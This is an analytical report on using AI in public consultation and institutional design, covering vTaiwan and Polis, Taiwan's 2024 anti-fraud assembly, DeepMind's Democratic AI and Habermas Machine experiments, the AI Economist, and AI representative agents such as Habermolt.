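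Uber now runs a registered taxi fleet that doesn't undercut the meter, according to Tang, and the same law lets ordinary taxis charge more when demand is high. Rural residents can also form co-operatives that use an app to drive elderly neighbours to hospital. These rules are close to what the participants wanted in 2015, so their agreement had a lasting influence. But it took fines and a second regulation, nearly four years after the first vote, to make Uber accept them. A government that wanted to apply a public consensus to frontier developers would presumably need similar powers.

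It is difficult to say how much the consultation improved the law. Ministers in other countries also made Uber register and pay for insurance, without asking the public to vote on statements. Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who helped to build the system. Tang co-wrote *vTaiwan*, an early study of the procedure, and the software's developers used the Uber case to showcase it in *Polis* (2021), by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues. Neither the taxi rules nor the company law had a comparison group, and nobody seems to have measured whether passengers became safer.

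### Who took part, and who had to listen

The participants in the Uber consultation were self-selected. Organisers publicised it through Facebook advertisements and networks of interested groups, so they mostly reached heavy internet users who already cared about the subject. Fewer than 2,000 people took part, in a country of over 23 million. (Shareable puts the number at 3,000, but the lower figure comes from the voting records.) Polis can show how the participants divide into groups, but it can't correct for the absence of people who never saw the advertisements.

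Moats and Tseng object to the division itself. The developers described the two final groups as supporters and opponents of Uber, but their map shows one continuous spread of people with two ends, and many statements won votes from both groups. A question that people could answer with yes or no probably encouraged the split. Participants also could not reply to each other or put two thoughts in one statement, because the software requires every statement to stand alone. Moats and Tseng think these limits may have hidden more varied positions and the beginnings of a conversation.

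Moderators had more influence than accounts focused on the algorithms suggest. They wrote the opening statements and removed or reworded many later ones. On the second day of voting, several participants complained at length that the government had ordered Uber to stop and then failed to enforce the order. A moderator deleted these complaints, possibly because they were too long. A shorter statement, which Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote as a replacement, added that citizens did not need to express an opinion on this. It received more negative votes than any other statement. But voters may have been rejecting the addition, in which case the result is weak evidence of what they thought about the original complaint.

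The larger weakness was that ministries did not have to do what participants recommended. The rules required officials to attend and explain themselves, which is more than most consultations achieve, but officials could do both and still refuse. By 2018 vTaiwan had discussed 26 issues, and its organisers claimed that 80 per cent had led to some government action, though, as in France, much depends on what counts as action.

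The procedure also relied on a few people. Tsai left the government in 2016, and Tang, who became a minister that year, put much of the effort into Join, an official website where petitions with 5,000 signatures get a formal response. Use of vTaiwan fell after about 2018, and the pandemic then interrupted the volunteers' regular meetings. They have since tried to revive it, and in another transcript from moda, a volunteer describes plans to use vTaiwan and a newer AI tool to discuss Taiwan's proposed law on AI. Some political scientists worry that assemblies leave no organisation behind. vTaiwan's volunteers stayed organised but lost influence after their sponsor left.

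### The 2024 assembly on information integrity

The digital ministry tried a different method in 2024. Scammers were filling social media with advertisements in which AI-generated likenesses of famous people recommended fake investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who reflected the population. They spent 23 March in small video groups discussing how AI and the large platforms should protect the integrity of information.

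Researchers at Stanford University supplied the meeting software, which divides speaking time and prompts quiet people without a human moderator. Chile's senate had used it in 2021 for a three-day deliberation among 514 people, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. The Taiwanese event was therefore closer to a citizens' assembly than to the Uber consultation. Random invitations reduced self-selection, although, as in British Columbia, only people who replied could take part.

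Large majorities favoured making platforms verify who was paying for advertisements and holding them responsible for scams. The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill in May, the legislature passed it on 12 July, and it became law on 31 July. Large platforms now have to check advertisers' identities and remove fraudulent advertisements. Those that fail to do so face fines and may share liability for victims' losses.

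Taiwan's law passed 111 days after the assembly and took effect 19 days later. Ireland took 20 months to act on its assembly's recommendations on abortion. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the number of AI workers the world could run would roughly triple in the time Taiwan needed and grow 200-fold in the time Ireland needed.

The assembly probably doesn't deserve all the credit for this speed. A 2023 amendment had already given platforms duties over investment advertisements, fraud was a leading public complaint, and hardly any politician wanted to oppose action against it. The ministry that organised the assembly would also regulate the platforms, so the officials asking for advice had both the power and the wish to act on it. The government was already moving, but the assembly could add useful evidence that the public would support strict duties on foreign companies and would not see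 them as censorship.

### What AI has added to consultation

Polis dates from 2012, and its mathematics is older. Unlike Polis, language models can read what people write. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) proposed adding them to the software, but warned that limits on how much text they could take in at once worsened the results. Models can now take in far more, and governments have begun to use them.

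The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examined 50 cases of AI use in public participation from 22 countries. The most common uses were analysing responses, answering citizens' questions through chatbots, and translation. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) concludes that AI can make participation more accessible and effective, but lists biased data, opaque systems and a lack of expertise in public bodies among the risks. The OECD cautions that the findings don't generalise, because researchers collected the cases through desk research.

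The study's clearest figure comes from Cambridge, England, where the city used an AI tool in 2024 to analyse residents' comments on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods. The council's consultation team estimated that the tool cut the time needed for the analysis by about half. In Finland the same year, more than 18,000 people took part in a national consultation that the innovation agency Sitra organised on Polis. These figures measure time saved and participation, so they don't show that a council or ministry made a better decision.

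Saving labour can still matter. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and one with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months, according to the OECD. The government has built a tool called Consult to find themes in responses, and estimates that using the tool everywhere would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. That is £267 an hour, so the estimate presumably includes more than analysts' pay. In a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and sped up the review, but did poorly at detecting themes that were missing.

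If analysis takes three months, a faster tool could noticeably shorten the response time. It would have made little difference in the Uber consultation, where the public finished voting in four weeks and the government then took most of a year. According to the OECD, researchers widely believe that AI can't repair the disconnect between participation and decisions. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

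Summaries can also make decisions worse. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might merge them into a general category or leave them out, and its readers would not know. He argues that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic, since public bodies lack the staff and legal powers to check the tools they buy.

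One of Weinberg's examples lacks support. He writes that AI tools processed input from over 100,000 respondents before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and that the results contributed to the declaration governments signed there. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its official summary of the preparations, describes 24 events with hundreds of participants, plus online question-and-answer sessions, but does not mention 100,000 respondents or any analysis by AI. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan* reports that the only elements open to the public were sessions on X and LinkedIn. Unless other records support Weinberg's account, the summit should not count as a case of AI-assisted consultation.

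A trial in the London borough of Camden tests whether software can extend deliberation itself. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, published by Demos, the think tank leading the project, describes its progress up to January 2026. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a relative needed social care. Organisers then chose 41 of them at random, to reflect the borough's population, for three online sessions. The wider public was then to comment on the resulting ideas before the smaller group reached its conclusions.

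Some of the small-group discussions had a trained facilitator, and in others the software prompted people who hadn't spoken. Between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt able to share their views in the sessions without a facilitator, and the groups improved with practice. But there were long silences, and one participant reported that two nervous people had hardly spoken. Several participants found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. Demos considers it unsettled whether human facilitators can be replaced, and this evidence supports that view. Facilitators are a large part of the cost of deliberation, so a good replacement would let many more people take part, but Camden's councillors would still decide what to do about social care.

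## Rules designed by a learning algorithm: the Democratic AI experiments

In a few laboratory experiments, researchers have let a learning algorithm write the rules, whereas opinion-mapping software helps people comment on rules that somebody else will write. This is the most literal case of AI-assisted institutional design so far. It also has better evidence than most of the others, because the researchers could run the same game under different rules with thousands of paid participants.

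Economists call a rule that turns what people do or report into an outcome, such as who gets a house and what they pay for it, a mechanism. In mechanism design, the designer starts with the outcome someone wants and looks for a rule that produces it, given that people know things the designer doesn't and look after their own interests.

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, illustrate this with two buyers who each submit one sealed bid. If the higher bidder wins at a price fixed in advance, both will exaggerate how much they want the item. If the winner pays her own bid, both will bid less than the item is worth to them. But if the winner pays the loser's bid, neither can gain by misstating its value to her. The Brier score similarly rewards honest forecasts.

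Such proofs are hard to extend. Economists have only partly worked out how to sell two items to two bidders for the most money, and taxes and voting systems are far more complicated. An algorithm that tries millions of rules might find a good one that nobody could derive.

### The investment game

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this at the AI company DeepMind with a four-player game. At the start of each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount. In the equal version, all four receive 10. Everyone privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6 and then divided among the players according to a rule.

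Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4. The rich player puts in 5 coins and the others put in all 4 of theirs. The fund is 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins, which three familiar rules would divide as follows:

| Rule | Paid to rich player | Paid to each poorer player | Rich player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| By contribution | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
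| By share of endowment given | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The rich player gave half of what she had and the others gave everything, so under the last rule they divide the fund in the ratio 0.5 : 1 : 1 : 1, and she gets a seventh.

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal division, a coin in the fund grows to 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so everyone is tempted to keep their coins and share in what the others give, and contributions fell as the rounds went on. Division by contribution removes that temptation but preserves the gap between rich and poor. Division by share of endowment narrows the gap at the rich player's expense. In the example she ends with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 if she had given nothing. As long as the others give everything, she loses by contributing any amount. In the experiments the poorer players soon learned to give more under this rule, but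 the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

### How the algorithm found its rule

Koster and colleagues wanted a rule that players would vote for. They searched for one in a loop:

1. They recorded people playing under a variety of rules, which gave them roughly 4,000 sets of pilot data.
2. They trained simulated players, small neural networks that predict a person's next contribution from what everyone has given and received so far.
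3. They trained another network to divide the fund. Simulated groups played ten rounds under its rule and ten under division by share of endowment, the strongest conventional rival, and then voted. The program adjusted the network to win more votes, 10,000 times over.
4. They tested the result on new people, who voted with money at stake.
5. They added the new games to their data and repeated the process.

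The simulated votes came from a simple formula. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was her own payout relative to her endowment. The chance that a simulated player preferred rule A to rule B was therefore

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is her total payout under A minus her total under B, with each payout divided by her endowment. If the two rules paid her the same, she was equally likely to choose either. If A paid her one extra endowment's worth over the whole game, she chose it about 80 per cent of the time. One consequence is that a coin paid to someone with an endowment of 4 counted for two and a half times as much as a coin paid to someone with 10. The algorithm therefore had a reason to favour poorer players even before counting how many of them there were.

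In the real elections, people first played ten rounds of equal division to learn the game, then ten rounds under each of two rules, in varying order. They voted for one of the two, then played four more rounds for money. Each rule's chance of being used in those rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

### How people voted

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
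|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Division by contribution | 60.8% |
| Division by share of endowment | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Trained human designers | 62.4% |

(The last figure was 63.3 per cent in the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).)

The AI's narrow win over division by share of endowment depended on how unequal the players' endowments were. Its rule took 64.5 per cent of the vote when everyone started with 10 coins, and 54.5 per cent when the poorer players had 8 or 6. With the most unequal endowments it took 47.4 per cent, statistically a tie. So it had no advantage over a rule philosophers had already thought of when dividing the money fairly was hardest. It also failed to beat the rule trained on self-interested players when endowments were equal, taking 47.9 per cent of the vote.

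The rule paid people roughly according to the share of their endowment they had given, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of it. It combined generosity to people who started with little and severity towards people who shirked, two ideas that usually belong to opposing political camps. Koster and colleagues had given the network no memory of earlier rounds, partly so that they could understand what it had learned.

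The rule trained on self-interested players was more extreme. When endowments were unequal, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the rich player, who soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. The assumption that people only want money had led to a poor prediction of how real people would react to such unfair treatment. This is good evidence for keeping the step in the loop that uses human data.

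The human designers were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They punished the rich player for stinginess less often than the algorithm did, and they under-rewarded poorer players who gave generously relative to their means. Beating them is a modest achievement, because the algorithm had seen about ten million simulated games and the humans weren't economists or legislators. Koster and colleagues rightly reply that the humans had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment, but few people have any experience of setting payout schedules.

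### Keeping a shared resource alive

Votes measure whether people accept a rule, which is one part of legitimacy. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that measured results. Four players shared a pool of 200 units, described to them as flowers in a field. Each round, a "manager" handed out flowers, the players decided how many to return, and the returned flowers grew by 40 per cent, up to the limit of 200. If the pool ran out, the game ended. To maintain a full pool, players had to return 1/1.4 of what they received, or about 71 per cent, and could keep the rest.

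Conventional rules did badly. When the manager divided the pool equally, players took advantage of one another, and only 5 per cent of games reached the fortieth and last round with all four still active. When the manager gave flowers in proportion to what each player had last returned, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in any later round. Under that rule 60 per cent of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players. An equal mixture of the two rules kept all four active in 30 per cent of games, and the rest collapsed.

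The researchers trained an algorithm to maximise the players' total takings, again using simulated players first. With real people, its rule produced about 150 per cent more than the best conventional rule. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for proportional division. About 65 per cent of games lasted, and in 55 per cent of those all four players were still taking part. The algorithm's rule gave little to defectors when the pool was low and a lot to everybody when it was high. When people gave nothing, it typically excluded them for one to five rounds, then made them a good offer to bring them back.

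The next step may matter more for real institutions. The researchers studied the policy and wrote a simple imitation that a person can understand:

payout = w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (share in proportion to last return)

where w = (pool / 200)²². When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 flowers w is already down to about 0.32, and at 180 it is about 0.1, so the manager rewards contributors almost exclusively until the field has nearly recovered. This formula earned as much as the algorithm in one experiment and slightly less than a retrained version in another, and it produced less inequality both times.

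Players also rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand than the retrained algorithm, and said they would rather play under it again. The comparison was not quite even, because the instructions explained how the formula worked but described only the algorithm's goal. Still, a legislature could debate and amend a formula like this, which it could hardly do with a neural network. If AI has a role in designing institutions, having it suggest ideas that people then simplify and debate looks more promising than having it run the institutions.

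### Taxing a simulated economy

Both experiments checked their simulations against real people. That is hard to do with a tax system, so *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used only simulation. Four or ten AI agents moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for coins. An AI planner set income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years and shared the revenue equally. The agents learned to maximise their own welfare while the planner learned to maximise society's, so each had to keep adapting to the other.

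The results were encouraging but limited. In a very simple economy, the planner arrived at the tax rates that are optimal under a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the more complex economy with four agents, it beat Saez's formula by 8 per cent on a welfare measure that gives extra weight to the poor, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The planner still did better when the agents learned to avoid tax legally by bunching their income into certain years. It is useful to discover such behaviour in a simulation before a government tries the policy on a country.

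The best tax depended heavily on details of the simulated world. Repeated runs of one world produced similar tax schedules, but moving the water or changing which agents could reach the wood produced different ones. Zheng and colleagues regard this as adaptability, but it is also a problem, because a government would need to know which of these worlds its country resembled. In the four-agent world, the highest rates fell on middle incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the original study's plan as setting marginal rates above 50 per cent on every income and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes, which hardly any voters would tolerate. Zheng and colleagues write that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

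### How far to trust a simulated society

Researchers now often use language models in simulations, where they can play citizens or traders without special training. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the simulation's rules. Chupilkin gave four AI buyers fixed values and four AI sellers fixed costs, which limited their total gains from trade to 120 points a period, and changed only how they traded.

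The agents achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains when a central market collected sealed bids and matched them, and 56.4 per cent when they bargained in random pairs. Buyers got 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them, because whoever posted tended to offer the other side too good a deal.

No model was best at everything. Google's Gemini scored 100 per cent in the central market but 35.2 per cent in an auction where agents arrived one at a time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 63.8 per cent in the central market and 81.4 per cent in that auction. If a ministry tested a reform on simulated citizens, the results might therefore depend more on its choice of model and the order in which the citizens spoke than on the reform.

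Chupilkin's experiment was small, using 2025 models and a single set of values and costs, and he doesn't claim that the percentages describe human markets. His results suggest that rules matter a great deal even when the participants stay the same, which is the basic reason to care about institutional design. But they also suggest that a simulation is a good test bed only if its builder has checked it against people. The 2025 pool experiment passed that check, since its simulated players predicted how real groups would fare even under a rule they had never seen, although they had learned from thousands of people playing the same game.

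Such data doesn't exist for a new institution. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they need people living under that rule to build the model. One remedy is to start with a random rule, record how people play and vote, train a slightly better rule, and repeat. In the investment game, this took about seven rounds to produce a rule more popular than strong human-designed ones. An amusement park could manage its queues this way, as Koster and colleagues suggest. Governments can't develop an AI treaty this way, because they would have to try out a random treaty first and then several revisions.

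### From four players to a real institution

In the laboratory, the step from a good rule to its adoption costs nothing, because the researchers who find the rule also run the game. Data collection for the 2022 study took about eight months, and the winning rule then governed the bonus rounds within minutes. Nobody had to persuade a cabinet. No government had asked for either rule, and Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. (Seven of the nine, Tacchetti and colleagues disclose, work for Google DeepMind and own Google stock, so they have no obvious motive to undersell it.)

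One obvious difference between the game and a country's economy is size. Four strangers playing for up to £8 can see everything that happens to the fund, unlike a country's taxpayers. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a learned rule can sustain cooperation when people deal only with their neighbours and those neighbourhoods overlap, which is closer to how economies work. The paper still assumes a planner who controls the allocation.

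The players also couldn't talk, form a party or pay someone to influence the designer. In a real dispute, a rich player would hire a lobbyist. People who know an algorithm is learning from their behaviour can also act strategically to sway the final rule, and Tacchetti and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the learned rules would withstand this. Frontier developers would have the money and expertise to try to sway the rule in their favour.

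Players also could not reject the designer. Those in the 2022 study chose between two rules and could not propose a third or ask for a different referee, and those in the 2025 study filled out a questionnaire but did not vote. They also didn't know whether a person or an algorithm was dividing the fund. Koster and colleagues concede that players might have preferred a human if they had known. A majority for a rule in a blind test is some evidence that people like its effects, but it doesn't show that they would accept the authority of whoever wrote it.

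An algorithm can search for the best rule only after people have decided what counts as best. The researchers chose votes as the goal in one study and total takings in the other. In the AI Economist, with ten agents, the two definitions of social welfare led to noticeably different taxes. With advanced AI, much of the argument is about which goal to choose, for example how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of disaster.

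Maximising votes also risks letting a majority exploit a minority. This looked harmless in the investment game because the majority was poor. If three players had started rich and one poor, the same method could have learned to please the three. The rich player also had some protection in the original game, since the others needed her coins and she could stop contributing. A minority with little to contribute would not have that leverage. Koster and colleagues suggest building safeguards for minorities into the goal, as constitutions do, but somebody would again have to decide whom to protect and how strongly.

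The researchers see the method as a way to develop policies that elected officials would then decide whether to carry out, and they are clear that they don't want "AI government". Tacchetti and colleagues add that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. Players could vote against a rule they disliked, but they couldn't explain why or hear what the others thought. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models will help people find agreement by talking as well as by voting.

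## AI as mediator and as representative in group deliberation

Raphael Koster, who led the investment game experiments, also worked on an AI mediator, a system that drafts statements that a group with differing views can accept. The members still take part in the deliberation themselves. Other researchers have since built AI representatives, which are agents that learn a person's views and deliberate in that person's place. Both save the organisers' time, but representatives also save the participants' time, and most of the arguments about representatives come from that difference.

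### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. It works like a human mediator who talks to each party privately and then proposes terms, so the participants never talk to one another. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes and usually involves five people:

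1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, averaging 65 words, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate "group statements".
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The program treats the predicted rankings as ballots and puts the statements it selects to the group, whose members then rank them for real.
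5. Each person privately writes a critique of the top-ranked statement.
6. The models draft and select again, this time using the critiques too. People rank the revised statements and then choose between the old winner and the new one.

Predicting votes lets the system compare more drafts than people would want to read. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by some of the same researchers, gives the example of 32 drafts. According to the essay, using predicted votes to simulate an election did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular.

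The rule for combining the ballots also matters. The essay mentions the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If one statement would beat every other in a two-way vote, it wins, and a further rule settles the cases where none would. Suppose five people have these predicted rankings:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

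B, the compromise, wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last.

This rule does not protect minorities the way Polis does. If three of the five ranked A first, A would win however much the other two hated it. The minority can still influence the result through its critiques. Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into numbers to estimate how much each side's opinions contributed to the statements. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight presumably rose because the people who disliked the first draft had the most to say about it.

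### How well the statements did

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators had some training and a bonus for each statement that won, but they weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show how the machine would do against an experienced mediator. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found its statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

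The critiques were useful. In three sets of groups, between 64 and 68 per cent of participants chose the revised statement over the first one. People might prefer whatever they have just worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some second-round statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked these below the statements that used the critiques.

Participants also agreed more afterwards. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every five groups. That is a small effect for one question, but it came from 15 minutes' work. In one set of groups, the share that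 were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

Groups that read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator did not converge. This suggests that a good summary of common ground helps groups converge in a way that exposure to other views alone doesn't. The summary may not need to come from an AI, because in a looser analysis, groups seemed to converge in much the same way when the human mediator's statement had won.

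The researchers then worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who reflected the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose about as much as before. Separate groups also showed some sign of shifting in the same direction on five of the questions. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the number of people in prison and from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

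Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that took up six weekends in British Columbia. It was also a research exercise, so no minister had to respond to it. The machine writes in seconds what takes a human mediator several minutes. That would make a large consultation much cheaper, but it would not make a government act sooner.

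### Later tests of AI mediators

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the Habermas Machine experiment. The nearest test also comes from Google DeepMind, and its results are less encouraging. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three to divide money among charities. Each group discussed three charities for five minutes in a live chat, then each member proposed a division. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the results, with more weight for groups that agreed, to give participants a reason to seek consensus.

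Parisi and colleagues compared three general-purpose models in one experiment. In the other, they compared an AI facilitator that mainly summarised, one that followed a list of principles for improving conversations that were going badly, and no facilitator. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either experiment, but participants preferred having it, most often because they found it inclusive. Neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people had taken part more equally. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion".

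The two sets of results are compatible. The Habermas Machine was specially trained on what people endorse, and its users wrote in private, whereas an ordinary model joined the charity groups in a hurried chat. But a council that buys a meeting assistant is more likely to get an ordinary model. The charity experiment also shows why participants' reported satisfaction is poor evidence that a mediator has improved a discussion.

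Researchers have had somewhat better results with disputes between two sides. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that an AI mediator suggested trade-offs between a buyer and a seller more often than human mediators did. Sellers did better with the AI when there was plenty of room for a deal that would benefit both sides. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI system prepared people for mediation about as well as human mediators did, judged by the trust and confidence people reported soon afterwards. It also predicted their preferences with about a third less error. These skills are useful for a negotiator's assistant, but the disputes were scenarios set up by researchers.

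An AI mediator may do little for people who lack power. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes business decisions in groups where some members were senior to others. In one version, an AI system reworded the dissenters' messages and passed them on. The dissenters took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the majority discounted anything that seemed to come from a machine. In another version, the AI made its own counterarguments, which left dissenters feeling less isolated. But the final decision matched the senior members' preferences 80 per cent of the time, whatever the AI did.

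It is also unclear how mediation will work in large groups, which are the main reason to want it. The Habermas Machine's groups had at most five members. Its designers warn in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that a system seeking the approval of thousands might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether it had made up some of the opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results ten tables at a time, so that people could inspect the statements at each level. The designers have not yet shown that this works, and a view held by one person at each table could disappear in the first merger even though 100 people hold it.

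### Sending an AI representative

People still have to write, read and vote, however fast the mediator is. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed largely at Google DeepMind, for removing most of that work. An agent interviews a person about a policy question and then joins a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI system revises a draft policy during the discussion.

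The researchers first tried this with simulated people whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 deliberations, these simulated people wrote rules for governing AI swarms, large groups of AI agents working together. They produced some interesting ideas, such as protecting agents that report misconduct by other agents, but they agreed as soon as the procedure allowed. Real people don't settle AI policy that easily, so the researchers changed the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another.

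They ran 5,947 of these budget deliberations, again with simulated people, and varied the agents' instructions at random to see what gave an agent influence. They measured influence by how close the final budget came to what the represented person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose someone wants to divide the money among four priorities, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group gives each 25 per cent. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

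An agent had more influence if it was told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating preferences as numbers also helped, and honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later did better, as did those running on Anthropic's Claude, while those running on a model from Mistral did worse. Whether an agent argued analytically or with personal stories made no significant difference.

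These results weaken the hope that agents will free deliberation from loud and stubborn people. A participant can gain an advantage by telling her agent to be long-winded and unyielding, and if everyone does so, the advantage disappears but the discussion gets worse. Organisers can limit message length and vary the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, though they have not tested this. Equalising the models would be harder if people brought their own, since better advocates might cost more.

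### How people felt about being represented

For the next experiment the researchers recruited real people, using quotas that matched the American population, and published their hypotheses in advance. Each of the 746 participants went through three processes in random order, dividing a budget for a different AI safety topic each time. At the end they rated their satisfaction with each:

| Process | What the participant did | Rating out of 10 |
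|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred taking part themselves, but they liked having a representative more than giving their views to a single AI system. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness was not statistically significant.

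The 68 per cent figure is consistent with a satisfaction questionnaire that people filled in after each process. On the ratings in the table, representatives closed only 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, a little over half. By both measures, they recovered a good part of what people value about participating.

The main limit is that no participant in the experiment discussed anything with another human. Even in the direct discussion, the participant's four partners were AI agents playing invented people, and some participants found it hard to keep up with them. A town meeting might be much more or much less satisfying. Participants split evenly when asked to compare a representative with a discussion among humans, but they had just tried a representative and had to imagine the human discussion. The budgets also involved no real money.

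Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though some complained that it gave in too easily, and one felt that it had been "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative were more inclined to want an agent to represent them, so companies selling AI representatives would have a commercial reason to make them concede less. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

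### Habermolt, a public platform

Habermolt, a public website where anyone can create an AI representative, gives some idea of what people do outside paid laboratory studies. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on the site's early use, when it had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and at regular intervals joins any open deliberation for which it judges those notes good enough. It can do this without the user knowing at the time.

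Low and colleagues first examined how well the agents represented their users by measuring how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative averaged 0.745, and opinions based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In the worst case, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about the user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar, so mixing models may not solve the problem.

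Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and diversity is an indirect measure, since users may really have agreed with each other. But when an agent knows little about its user's views on a subject, the language model's own tendencies seem likely to shape what the agent says.

Any agent can then propose a group statement, all the agents rank the proposals, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Low and colleagues used two AI judges to compare this method with nine others. In 62 per cent of comparisons, one judge rated Habermolt's statement as more representative of the agents' views than a statement that a single model wrote directly from their opinions. The other judge did so in 93 per cent. But the judges gave Habermolt's statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on, while statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

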